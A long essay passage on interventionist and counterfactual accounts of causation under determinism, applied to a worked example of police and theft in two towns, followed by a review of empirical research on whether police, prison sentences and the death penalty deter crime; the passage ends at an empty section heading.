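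The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives Woodward's four conditions for a proper intervention. Suppose a council wants to know whether theft depends on how likely people think they are to get caught, and sends out leaflets that state a new figure for the risk. The conditions then come to this:

- The leaflets alone fix what people believe about the risk, overriding whatever shaped that belief before.
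- They don't affect theft by any other route, as they would if they had job advertisements on the back.
- Nothing that affects theft by another route causes the council to send them. A council that sends leaflets only when wages are rising breaks this condition.
- They leave the other causes of theft as they are.

A good test of causation doesn't depend on free will. If an experimenter freely decides to set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, the needle will still go with storms, even though it doesn't cause them. A natural process with no person involved can count as an intervention, and an intervention can be fully determined as long as its causes are unrelated to the other things that affect the outcome. If the council tosses a coin to decide which half of the town gets leaflets, the flick of somebody's thumb determines how the coin lands, but the flick has nothing to do with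 how much the people in either half could gain from stealing.

A defender of version (c) can object that the third condition always seems to fail in a determined world, because the complete past determines both the coin toss and the gains. Pearl wrote that "if you wish to include the whole universe in the model, causality disappears", because nothing is left outside the universe to intervene.

The conditions are meant for particular factors, such as wages or the weather, and a model of theft in one town has no variable for the state of the whole universe. The features of the past that settled the coin toss were mostly facts about the thumb that flipped the coin, and changing them slightly would have changed the toss without changing anybody's wages. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disagrees with Pearl about the universe. He thinks we can imagine its whole state set differently and work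 out from the laws what would follow. But if Pearl is right, version (c) fails, because it treats the state of the whole universe a thousand years ago as a cause of everything, and that state isn't a cause.

Intervening is itself a kind of causing, so the test would be circular as a definition of causation for people who have no idea what causes are. The council can still use it to find out whether beliefs affect theft, because it doesn't have to know that beforehand. It does have to know how leaflets affect beliefs and what else affects theft.

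### Two towns

Pearl represents causes with "structural equations", which set the value of each factor in a model from the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces one factor's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. As *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains, only factors downstream of the one changed can then come out differently.

Pearl's mathematical account of how causing differs from coinciding, one of the most influential, assumes determinism. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), he restricts his approach to causally deterministic domains. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) quotes the explanation that in his models "randomness surfaces owing merely to our ignorance of the underlying boundary conditions".

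Suppose two towns each have 100 residents, and each resident has one chance to steal in a year. In each town, one resident would gain £1 by stealing, another £2, and so on up to £100. The fine for theft is £200 and everybody puts the chance of getting caught at 10%, so the expected penalty is £20. As in Carl's first sum, thieves keep what they take even if they are caught. Everyone who would gain more than the expected penalty steals and nobody else does, so each town has 80 thefts.

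In Town A, shopkeepers complain and the council hires more police. The residents see them on the streets and come to think the chance of getting caught is 30%. The expected penalty is now £60, and only the 40 people who would gain £61 or more still steal.

In Town B, a factory opens. Its taxes pay for more police, but they work in an office where nobody notices them, so everyone still puts the chance of being caught at 10%. The factory also raises wages. Because stealing means losing a day's pay, the higher wages cut every gain from theft by £40, so the person who would have gained £100 now gains £60. Only residents whose original gain was £61 or more still gain more than the expected penalty of £20, so again 40 people steal.

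The figures for the two towns are identical. Each hired police and each went from 80 thefts to 40. If determinism is true, the past settled all of it in both places. The equations nevertheless differ. Let N be 1 if the council hires the police and 0 if it doesn't, let q be the chance of capture that residents believe in, and let w be the number of pounds by which wages have cut each gain. In both towns

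thefts = 100 − 200q − w

as long as the answer isn't below zero. In Town A, q = 0.1 + 0.2N, and w is 0. In Town B, q = 0.1 whatever N is, and w is 40 because of the factory.

We can find the effect of the police on theft by replacing whatever fixed N with N = 0. In Town A, q then drops back to 0.1, and there are 100 − 20 = 80 thefts. In Town B, q doesn't change, and the factory stays open because it comes before the police in the causal order, so there are 100 − 20 − 40 = 40 thefts.

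| | Thefts before | Thefts with the new police | Thefts that year without them | Thefts the police prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Town B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The police in Town A reduced theft. In Town B, theft fell as the police arrived, but the factory caused both, which makes it a confounder. Every resident of both towns follows a fixed rule, and no step in either history could have gone differently given what came before it. The 40 thefts that Town A's police prevented were never going to happen, but the police still made a difference. For Lewis, making a difference means only that things would have gone differently if the police had acted differently.

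The equations also show why hiring police did not deter theft in Town B. If the council sent out leaflets that convinced everyone the chance of capture was 30%, the expected penalty would be £60. Since no gain is now larger than £60, nobody would steal. Fear of the fine works in Town B just as it does in Town A, but hiring police in Town B doesn't create that fear.

Somebody with only the yearly figures couldn't tell the towns apart, because Town A's equations would fit Town B's numbers perfectly despite being wrong for Town B. In general, different sets of equations can imply the same observed correlations but different effects of an intervention. Finding out which set is right takes evidence from places where police numbers changed and wages didn't, or the other way round. We could have that evidence even if determinism is true.

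Crossing out one equation can still mislead. Suppose that if Town A's council hadn't hired police, the shopkeepers would have jointly hired private guards, who would also have raised the believed chance to 30%. There would then have been 40 thefts without the police, so the subtraction gives zero thefts prevented by the police, even though the residents who refrained from stealing did so because they had seen police.

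Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which one gunman kills a victim whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot. They usually hold fixed the fact that the second gunman doesn't shoot, then ask what would have happened without the first. If we likewise keep the guards absent and take away the police, Town A has 80 thefts. A council that wants to know whether it wasted its money needs the answer that allows for the guards, while someone who wants to know why the residents didn't steal needs the answer that keeps the guards absent.

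### If the council had voted no

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature ruled out the police being absent, so it may not be clear what we are imagining when we imagine a situation without them.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, illustrates the puzzle with a blink. We naturally suppose that if you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, the distant past and the laws of nature would still have been the same. But if determinism is true, that past and those laws together entail that you didn't blink that extra time, so at least one of them would have had to be different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) calls this a dilemma for anyone who wants to make sense of counterfactuals in a deterministic world.

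Lewis lets the laws be broken, but only slightly. His example is the claim that if Richard Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. He assumes that the button and the missiles work perfectly and that nobody can stop an attack once it starts. He then imagines a world exactly like ours until shortly before Nixon presses the button, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws. Nixon presses it, everything follows our laws from then on, and the missiles fly. Lewis calls the firing of the neurons a tiny miracle, meaning that it breaks the laws of our world, not that he thinks such things happen.

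Critics objected that a world in which a second tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire would look much more like ours, since it would still have its cities. Lewis replied that this rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. In his ranking, the most important thing is to avoid large and widespread breaches of law, followed by keeping an exact match with the facts over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding even small breaches. The second miracle wouldn't restore an exact match, because Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button, the wire would be slightly warm and his gin bottle would be emptier.

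Suppose Town A's council voted five to four for the new police. On Lewis's account, we imagine a small miracle in which a few extra neurons fire in one councillor's head just before the vote, so that the motion fails. After that, the laws of nature hold as usual. Nobody sees any new police, everyone still puts the chance of capture at 10%, and 80 people steal. We may not add a second miracle that makes the residents believe the chance is 30% anyway, even though the town would then look more like the real one.

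Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ. Lewis had objected that the differences might get larger the further back we go, until history was quite unlike the real one. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, a history can stay as close as we like to the actual one for any finite time if its starting state is close enough. Small differences also tend to grow quickly, so one too small to notice last week can make different neurons fire today. If the councillor had voted no, the past would have differed all the way back, but only in the positions and speeds of particles. The shopkeepers would still have complained, the fine would still have been £200, and 80 people would have stolen.

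On Dorr's view, the microscopic past depends in a sense on how the councillor votes. Dorr denies that this sort of dependence is enough for causation, so his view doesn't imply that the vote could alter the past. He points out that Lewis needs a little of this dependence too, since Lewis allows that if the councillor had voted differently, things would already have been different shortly before the vote.

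Pearl dispenses with Lewis's miracles and substitutes "minisurgeries" on the model, which is what crossing out an equation amounts to.

| Account | What differs when the council votes no | Thefts in Town A | Thefts in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A few neurons break our laws just before the vote | 80 | 40 |
| Dorr | Our laws hold, and particles were always in slightly different places | 80 | 40 |
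| Pearl | The model says "no police" in place of whatever fixed the vote | 80 | 40 |

The accounts agree because none of them changes the wages, the fine or what anyone could gain from stealing. Philosophers have good reasons to argue about which account is right, and incompatibilists have a well-known argument about whether the councillor was able to vote no, but the number of thefts doesn't depend on how either dispute is settled.

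### Changing too much of the past

One way of imagining the failed vote gives a different number of thefts. Suppose Town A's council turns down requests for police only when wages have gone up. Somebody might argue that if it had voted no, wages must have risen, perhaps by enough to cut every gain by £40. On this argument, there would have been 40 thefts without the police, the same number as with them, so the police did nothing.

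Lewis calls this kind of reasoning "back-tracking" and illustrates it with another philosopher's example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be happy to help. This reasoning is briefly persuasive, but it would be bad advice to give Jim, because asking wouldn't undo the quarrel. Likewise, a vote against the police wouldn't raise anybody's wages.

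Historians can properly use back-tracking to work out what must have been different for a vote to go the other way. But it is the wrong way to find out how the police affect theft, because it lets the cause of the vote vary along with the vote, and that cause may affect theft by itself. Anyone who says that the past settled both the penalty and the crime rate, so everything else might have been different too with a different penalty, reintroduces the confounder in the same way.

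The date of the imagined change also matters. If all of Town A's new police had been off sick one morning, the residents would still have put the chance of capture at 30%, because they had seen police for months, and they would have stolen no more than usual. If the council had never hired the police, 80 people would have stolen that year. Both answers can be right because they concern different changes, a morning's absence and a policy.

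Some changes are too large to make by altering a few neurons. Dorr's example is the claim that if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, the United States would have been left without a president. The comet would have had to be on a different course for weeks or even years, so astronomers would probably have seen it coming and the government could have got out. We can avoid this by imagining that the astronomers somehow missed it, but then we are choosing to add an assumption.

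The question of how much crime there would be if a country had never punished anyone is more like the comet case than the council vote. Several centuries would have had to go differently, and the answer depends on how we imagine them. Perhaps families would have taken revenge instead, or people would have built stronger doors. The answer to a question about a few more police, or a fine of £400 instead of £200, depends much less on what we imagine.

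## Does punishment in fact reduce crime?

Researchers have to use crime records to work out how a penalty affected crime. The records that attract the most attention are from the United States, where the homicide rate fell by 43% between 1991 and 2001, violent crime by 34% and property crime by 29%. Over the same period the prison population grew by about 70% and the number of police by about 14%. Many people concluded that getting tougher on crime had caused the fall.

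### The fall of the 1990s

In *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004), the American economist Steven Levitt attributed nearly all of the fall to four causes. The table gives his rough estimate of how much each one lowered crime.

| Cause | Homicide | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people in prison | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| More police | 5–6% | 5–6% | 5–6% |
| The end of the crack cocaine epidemic | 6% | 3% | 0% |
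| Legal abortion | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Levitt attributed little or none of the fall in crime in the 1990s to the strong economy, new policing methods, gun laws or executions. He also attributed little of it to demography, because the number of teenagers was rising even as the population as a whole grew older.

The police figure comes from earlier research suggesting that 1% more police lowers crime by about 0.4%, so 14% more police should lower it by 5% or 6%. The prison figure was calculated similarly. Both figures are therefore only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and the prison estimates combine the effect of deterring people with the effect of locking them up.

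Critics first challenged the claim that legal abortion had reduced crime. Levitt and John Donohue had argued that unwanted children are more likely to grow up to offend, and that fewer were born in the United States after 1973. Christopher Foote and Christopher Goetz found a programming error in one of their tests. When they corrected it and counted arrests per head, the effect in that test largely vanished. Donohue and Levitt replied that it returned with better data. The prison estimate is also disputed. Levitt had credited rising imprisonment with roughly a third of the total fall in crime. The Brennan Center's *What Caused the Crime Decline?*, which examines thirteen candidate causes, credits it with about 6% of the 1990s fall in property crime and none of the fall in violent crime.

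The fall in American crime in the 1990s is hard to attribute to American policy, because crime in Canada fell at about the same time and by nearly as much, as Franklin Zimring pointed out in *The Great American Crime Decline* (2007). Canada's homicide rate dropped by about a third in the 1990s, although its imprisonment rate stayed about the same and it ended the decade with fewer police per head. Crime then fell in much of western Europe too. American prisons may still have reduced crime, but something the countries had in common probably caused much of the decline.

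One possible explanation for the fall in crime is better security technology. Farrell, Tseloni and colleagues argued in *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* (2011) that devices such as electronic immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its own key, made theft harder in many countries at once. Another is the removal of lead, which harms children's brains, from petrol in rich countries from the 1970s onwards. In *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (2022), Higney, Hanley and Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and concluded that the drop in lead pollution might explain between 7% and 28% of the fall in American homicide. They also found that journals had favoured larger estimates.

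In The Marshall Project's *10 not entirely crazy theories explaining the great crime decline* (2014), three leading researchers assessed ten explanations and disagreed about which were right. National figures may not be enough to settle the question, because a national fall in crime is a single event during which many possible causes change.

The raw correlation between imprisonment and crime can be positive or negative. Between 2009 and 2019, the American prison population fell from about 1.6 million to 1.4 million. The burglary rate fell by 54% over the same period, based on figures in the FBI's annual crime report, *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

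### Murder since 2020

A second large fall in the murder rate is under way. The FBI's estimates of murders per 100,000 people are below. The FBI warns that its 2021 figure isn't comparable with the others because too few police forces sent in data that year.

| 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

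The murder rate for 2025 ties those of 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the series began in 1936, and 2026 looks lower still. The FBI's preliminary count for January to June shows 23.0% fewer murders than a year earlier. Lopez and Boxerman (2026), in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, found that homicide fell 18% over the same months in 30 large cities, to 51% below its level in the first half of 2022. Contreras (2026), in *Murders plunge 15% in America's biggest cities*, has the latest figures, which cover 66 large police agencies through the end of September. Homicides fell 15.2% overall and declined in 49 of the 66 places, but they rose 24.5% in New York City. The three counts cover different places and months, and all are provisional.

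Politicians and experts disagree about why homicides fell. According to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), President Trump took credit, citing among other things the deployment of the National Guard, a military reserve, in Washington. Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, said the cause was "about as clear as a glass of milk". He pointed out that murder was falling in cities with very different policies and politics, and that it had begun to fall in 2022, under another president. In Washington's figures for 2026, homicides were down 29.9% and robberies were up 41.1%, so they could be used to argue either for or against the Guard's effectiveness.

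Kaste (2026), in *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low*, reports two other explanations for the fall in murders. Gary Ernsdorff, a Seattle-area prosecutor, thinks life is getting back to normal after the pandemic, which left young people idle and out of school. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe objects that other developed countries had the pandemic without such a rise in crime. He attributes the American rise to the upheaval after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, when the police pulled back for a year or two, and the fall to their return.

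Ratcliffe's comparison is a good reason to doubt that the pandemic is the whole explanation, but it can't rule out that the pandemic did more damage in a country with so many guns. If Ratcliffe is right, the fall is evidence that policing reduces crime, but not that longer sentences do.

### How the figures mislead

The pandemic and the police withdrawal came within months of each other, so each may confound estimates of the other's effect on crime, as the factory did for the police in Town B. Confounding is the most familiar error, and two others affect nearly all the raw figures on punishment.

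Comparing cities can hide the effect of police on crime because crime also leads governments to hire police, a problem called reverse causation. Suppose that each officer prevents 5 burglaries a year. A quiet city that would have 1,000 burglaries without any police hires 40 officers and has 800. A rougher city that would have 2,000 hires 100 officers and has 1,500. The rougher city has 60 more officers and 700 more burglaries, so someone comparing the two may wrongly conclude that police are useless or worse.

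The mistake can also make the police look more effective than they are. In 2025 arrests for violent crime in the United States fell by about 2% while violent crime fell by 9.3%, so arrests per crime rose by roughly 8%. A greater certainty of punishment may have reduced crime, but the ratio would also have risen if crime had fallen for some other reason and left detectives with fewer cases.

The other problem is that deterrence is hard to separate from incapacitation, and El Salvador is the extreme recent case. Under a state of emergency that began in March 2022, the government arrested more than 80,000 people, and the official homicide rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 in 2021 to 1.9 in 2024. Locking up so many gang members must have prevented some murders by itself, and the arrests presumably frightened others too, but the national rate doesn't show how much each effect contributed. The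 rate had also been falling before the emergency, from over 100 in 2015, so the emergency doesn't explain the whole decline.

### Threats by post

A cleaner study needs people who face different penalties, or different risks, for reasons unconnected with how much they want to offend. The simplest way to get them is to send out threats at random, as the council could do by tossing a coin to decide who gets its leaflets.

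*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authorities tested whether the threat of an audit changes what people declare. From a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, some people, chosen at random, received a letter saying that their next tax return would certainly be audited. Others received a letter saying that half of the people in their group would be audited, and the rest got no letter. The letters raised self-reported income, and the certain audit raised it more than the even chance. They had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authorities, which people had little hope of hiding.

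*Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2013) reports a similar experiment in Austria on about 50,000 people whom the authorities suspected of watching television without a licence. Letters of every kind led many of them to pay. A letter that stressed the high risk of detection led more people to pay than a neutral one, but appeals to fairness and information about what other people did added nothing.

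These letter experiments come closest to a pure test of a threat. Choosing recipients at random rules out confounders and reverse causation, and the letters can't reduce offending through incapacitation because they don't imprison anyone. But the results may not apply to crimes like robbery, because robbers lack the time to think that tax and licence evaders have.

### Prisoners with time hanging over them

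In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon that, by accident, came close to assigning prison sentences by lottery. *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime* (Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio, 2020) reports that the pardon unexpectedly released about a third of the country's prisoners. Anyone released who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the new sentence plus whatever had been left of the old one.

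Suppose two men each received three years for similar burglaries, and one went to prison a year before the pardon and the other two years before. The first is released with two years left to serve if he reoffends, and the second with one, only because they entered prison on different dates. Simply comparing long and short sentences would mislead, because judges give longer ones to people who are more likely to reoffend, but these two men received the same sentence.

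Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed the former prisoners for seven months. Each extra month of expected sentence lowered the chance that a man would return to crime by 0.16 percentage points, so the first burglar would be about 1.9 points less likely to reoffend than the second. They estimated the elasticity at −0.74, so a 10% longer expected sentence goes with about 7.4% less reoffending.

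Incapacitation can't explain this, because both men are free. But among men with the same sentence, those with a month more left to serve have served a month less. If prison makes people behave worse, the first burglar may behave better partly because he spent less time there.

The same pardon also gives some idea of the effect of incapacitation. Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, found that crime in Italy rose sharply after the prisoners were released.

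American gun laws offer another way to separate the effect of the threat of prison from the effect of keeping criminals off the streets. Many states added years to the sentence of anyone who carries a gun while committing a serious crime. Armed robbers would have gone to prison for some years anyway, so at first these laws don't take any more of them off the streets, and an early fall in gun robberies has to come from the threat of a longer sentence. *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration Using Sentencing Enhancements* (Abrams, 2012) compared states that passed these laws at different times and found that gun robberies fell by about 5% within three years.

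### Either side of a line

Laws often set sharp thresholds, and people just above and just below one are nearly alike. In Washington State, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more faces at least a day in jail, a fine and the loss of his licence for 90 days. At 0.15 the minimum rises to two days in jail and a year without a licence. Drivers at 0.079 and 0.081 have drunk practically the same amount, and neither can choose the reading.

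Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, used Washington State's breath tests from 1999 to 2007 to compare drivers just above and just below the blood-alcohol levels at which penalties increase. Those just over 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points less likely to be caught drink-driving again in the next four years, a fall of about 17%. Crossing 0.15 lowered the rate by a further point, or 9%. Heavier drinkers get heavier punishments and also reoffend more, which would hide any benefit of punishment in an ordinary comparison, but drivers just either side of a threshold had drunk almost the same amount. Losing a licence for 90 days can't account for a difference over four years, though any alcohol treatment that the courts ordered might account for some of it.

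In Florida, as in most American states, a person who commits a crime the day before turning 18 usually goes before a juvenile court, while a person who commits one a day later faces the much harsher adult court. Young people grow up gradually, so a sudden drop in offending at exactly 18 would be due to the harsher penalties. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), Lee and McCrary looked for such a drop in the state's records of arrests for serious crimes and found almost none. The odds of offending fell by about 2%, and the data ruled out a fall of 11% or more. Lee and McCrary concluded that making sentences 10% longer would cut offending by young people by 1.3% at most.

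The estimates from these two careful studies of prison sentences differ by a factor of more than five. One reason may be that the Italian prisoners each knew exactly how many months they faced, while a 17-year-old in Florida may have had only a vague idea of how the adult courts would treat him.

On average, serving time in prison doesn't seem to deter people from offending again. Petrich and colleagues (2021), in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, combined 116 studies and found that prison has no effect on later offending, or raises it slightly, compared with punishments outside prison. Norway is an exception. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Bhuller and colleagues (2020), in *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*, compared people who happened to get strict or lenient judges and found that prison lowered the chance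 of reoffending within five years by nearly 30 percentage points. But the drop was concentrated among people who hadn't been working beforehand, many of whom got job training in prison, so this is an example of punishment reducing crime through rehabilitation rather than deterrence.

### Police on the street

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because police go where the crime is. A terrorist attack can help researchers because it sends police to places chosen for a different reason. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police around the clock outside Jewish and Muslim institutions throughout the country to prevent more bombings. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, counted car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods of the city before and after the attack. Car thefts fell by about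 75% on the blocks with a guard, compared with blocks that had none nearby.

The guards were sent for reasons unrelated to car theft, so reverse causation is ruled out. Incapacitation is mostly ruled out too, because arresting thieves would have reduced thefts across the neighbourhood, and thefts a couple of blocks away hardly changed. Thieves seem to have seen the policeman and left the cars near him alone, but they may have stolen others instead. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reanalysed the data in *Do Police Reduce Crime? A Reexamination of a Natural Experiment* and found signs that some thefts had moved to nearby blocks.

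The London bombings of July 2005 allow a test on a larger area. For six weeks afterwards, the police put about a third more officer-hours into central London. Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, found that crime there fell relative to the outer boroughs, by about 0.3% to 0.4% for every 1% of extra policing, which is close to the figure Levitt used. The fall is hard to explain by frightened commuters and tourists staying away and leaving fewer people to rob, because crime went straight back up when the extra police left, before travel into the centre had recovered.

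Ashworth writes in *The Common Sense and Complications of General Deterrent Sentencing* that lawbreaking, mostly theft, rose when police went on strike in Liverpool in 1919 and Melbourne in 1923, and when occupied Denmark lost its police force in 1944. He notes that these were unusual times for other reasons too.

Patrols can also be assigned at random. Crime is concentrated in a few places, such as one corner or one row of bars, which criminologists call hot spots. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose 55 of 110 hot spots to get about twice as much patrol as the others for a year (*General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, 1995). In those 55, calls to the police about crime were between 6% and 13% lower than they would otherwise have been, and observers saw about half as much disorder. *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction* (Braga and colleagues, 2019)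 reviews 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed a worthwhile reduction. Where researchers also measured crime on the surrounding streets, it fell more often than it rose.

The largest experiment, in Bogotá, had less encouraging results. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled patrols, better street lighting and cleaning, both or neither. Blattman and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found modest direct effects and signs that property crime had moved to nearby streets. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% or 3%, although homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5%.

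Researchers have recently begun to study what police should do at crime hot spots. *Disorder Policing to Reduce Crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) combined 59 tests of policing aimed at problems such as litter, drunkenness and derelict buildings. On average, crime was 26% lower than in the comparison areas. Most of the benefit came from police working with residents to fix problems in particular places. Rounding up individuals for minor offences had no reliable effect, which counts against the view that arrests are what deters. Repairing a place also removes opportunities for crime, so the 26% reduction may not all come from fear of being caught.

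### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Ashworth cites a Cambridge review that found much stronger support for certainty than for severity. Ashworth also cites the criminologists Cheryl Webster and Anthony Doob, who concluded that no consistent body of evidence shows that harsher sentences deter more crime, within the range that a Western democracy might consider. Among the American states that toughened their sentences, some then had less crime and others had more.

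Ashworth gives several reasons why longer sentences might achieve so little. Many offenders don't know that sentences have become longer. Burglars interviewed in prison typically hadn't known the likely sentence at the time of their crimes, and another study found that beliefs about sentences were at most weakly related to actual sentences. The chance of being caught can also be very low. In London in 2017–18, the police solved only 7% of robberies and 6% of burglaries. And the formal penalty may matter less to people than the shame or job loss that comes with any conviction.

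Impatience is another reason that a longer sentence may deter less than a higher chance of being caught. Suppose a man cares 20% less about each year than about the one before it. If the first year in prison counts as 1, ten years count as about 4.5, and an eleventh, which wouldn't start for a decade, adds only 0.1. The sentence is 10% longer but little more than 2% worse to him. If the police instead become 10% more likely to catch him, the whole expected penalty rises by 10%.

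Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars past speed cameras in the Czech Republic. The authorities ticketed only drivers above a certain speed, which let the researchers compare drivers just above it with drivers just below. Receiving a ticket cut speeding by a third and repeat offences by 70%, and the effect was still there two years later. A bigger fine made little further difference. Most of the effect apparently came from drivers learning that the cameras worked.

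But the rule that certainty beats severity has limits, and people often state it too strongly.

Severity does sometimes deter, as the Italian pardon and the American gun laws showed. Under California's "three strikes" law of 1994, people with two convictions for serious crimes face 25 years to life for a third felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. Felony arrests were 17% to 20% lower in the first group. This deterrence is very expensive, since the state has to pay for the decades in prison of those the law fails to deter.

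Making punishment more certain doesn't always reduce crime either. Ashworth describes a study of fare-dodging on public transport in Zurich. Fare-dodging fell sharply when the operators added ticket inspectors in 2003, but adding more in 2006 had no effect. Perhaps the passengers who could be deterred had already started buying tickets.

The evidence for swiftness, the third element of the classical theory, is similarly disappointing. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation frequent drug tests and, if they failed, a few days in jail almost immediately. In a randomised trial, 21% of those in the programme had a new arrest within a year, against 47% of the others. Researchers later repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 people in four mainland states and found no real difference in arrests.

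The police studies measure the risk of being caught, usually immediately and by a nearby officer. They provide little evidence on whether a higher chance of conviction after someone is caught would have as much effect. They also don't show that the sentence is irrelevant. If being caught had no consequences, it is hard to see why an officer's presence would deter a car thief.

The elasticities of the different studies aren't strictly comparable, but it helps to see them together.

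| What rose by 10% | Who | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Police on the streets | London, 2005 | 3–4% |
| Expected sentence | Pardoned prisoners, Italy | about 7% |
| Expected sentence | Young people, Florida | 1.3% at most |

The Italian figure is the highest, but it doesn't refute the usual rule, because it comes from people who each faced a personal and precise threat. A parliament that adds a year to the maximum sentence for burglary is much more likely to get Florida's result. Open Philanthropy's *The Impacts of Incarceration on Crime* (2017), a review that covers the Italian study among others, concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime in the United States today. According to the review, prison prevents crimes while it lasts but also makes people somewhat more likely to offend afterwards, and the two effects roughly cancel out. This conclusion is about making a harsh system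 harsher. A country that hardly punished burglary might reduce crime a good deal more by introducing six-month prison sentences than the United States does by adding six months to its existing ones.

### The death penalty

Researchers have argued more over the statistics on executions than on any other punishment, but they have resolved almost nothing. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution prevented seven or eight murders. Some later researchers found that executions prevented more murders than that, others found that they prevented none, and others found that they led to more murders.

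*Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a 2012 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that existing studies are uninformative about whether capital punishment lowers, raises or has no effect on the homicide rate, and that nobody should use them to make policy. Its first main criticism was that researchers had ignored the prison sentences murderers would otherwise face. To measure the effect of capital punishment, they needed to know how much execution adds to the threat of a long prison sentence, possibly for life, and the severity of that sentence also varies from state to state. The second was that researchers had guessed at how potential murderers see the risk of execution. Since 1976 the states had executed only about 15% of the people they sentenced to death, usually after many years, and no one knew how that affected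 potential murderers' view of the risk.

Charles Manski and John Pepper, who had both worked on the committee's report, showed how little the figures settle in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty: Partial Identification Analysis Using Repeated Cross Sections* (2013). The Supreme Court had stopped all executions in 1972 and allowed them again in 1976. So in 1975 no state had a valid death penalty, and by 1977 there were 32 that did. These are the murder rates per 100,000 people:

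| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States that brought the penalty back | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| States that didn't | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Comparing the two groups of states in 1977 suggests that the death penalty adds 2.8 murders per 100,000 people. Comparing the first group's murder rates in 1975 and 1977 suggests that it prevents 0.6. Subtracting the second group's change (−1.1) from the first group's (−0.6) suggests that it adds 0.5. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but each estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the death penalty. The first is right only if the two groups would have had the same murder rate, the second only if nothing else changed between 1975 and 1977, and the third only if murder rates would have followed the same trend in both groups. The table cannot show which assumption is true.

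Newer work avoids some, but not all, of these problems. Several states have suspended executions since 2000. Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the Effect of Death Penalty Moratoriums on Homicide Rates Using the Synthetic Control Method*, compared each of them with a weighted average of other states that had matched its homicide rate until the suspension, and found no evidence that suspending executions increased homicide. This counts against a large deterrent effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one, because executions are rare and murder rates vary a great deal from year to year, as they have since 2020.

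Nobody knows how many murders executions prevent, if any, so nobody can properly cite that number as a reason for keeping them. This ignorance isn't evidence that executions have no effect.

### The same figures in a world of chance

A determinist and an opponent of determinism could agree on the results of all these studies. In Hansen's study, about 12% of drivers just over the threshold would have been caught drink-driving again without the penalty, but about 10% were. If determinism is true, the past had settled whether each driver would be caught again. Had their readings been slightly lower, so that they escaped the penalty, on balance two more in every hundred would have been caught again. If determinism is false, perhaps each driver had a 10% chance of being caught again instead of 12%, and luck decided the outcome. The records would look the same either way, so no number of breath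 tests could show whether determinism is true.

If fatalism were true of drink-driving and tax evasion, a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 and a letter from the tax office would have no effect, but both do. Determinism does not predict how large these effects should be. It is equally compatible with the Danish taxpayers, who responded to a letter, and the Florida teenagers, who barely responded to turning eighteen.

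## Does deterrence require free will, or does it require determinism?

Students of criminology usually learn that deterrence theory assumes free will. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1748) held almost the opposite view in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, that all lawmakers assume motives act on people as regularly as causes act in nature. Determinists who believe in deterrence are contradicting themselves if the textbooks are right, but if Hume is right, the contradiction lies in believing in deterrence while denying that anything settles our choices in advance.

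### Two schools of criminology

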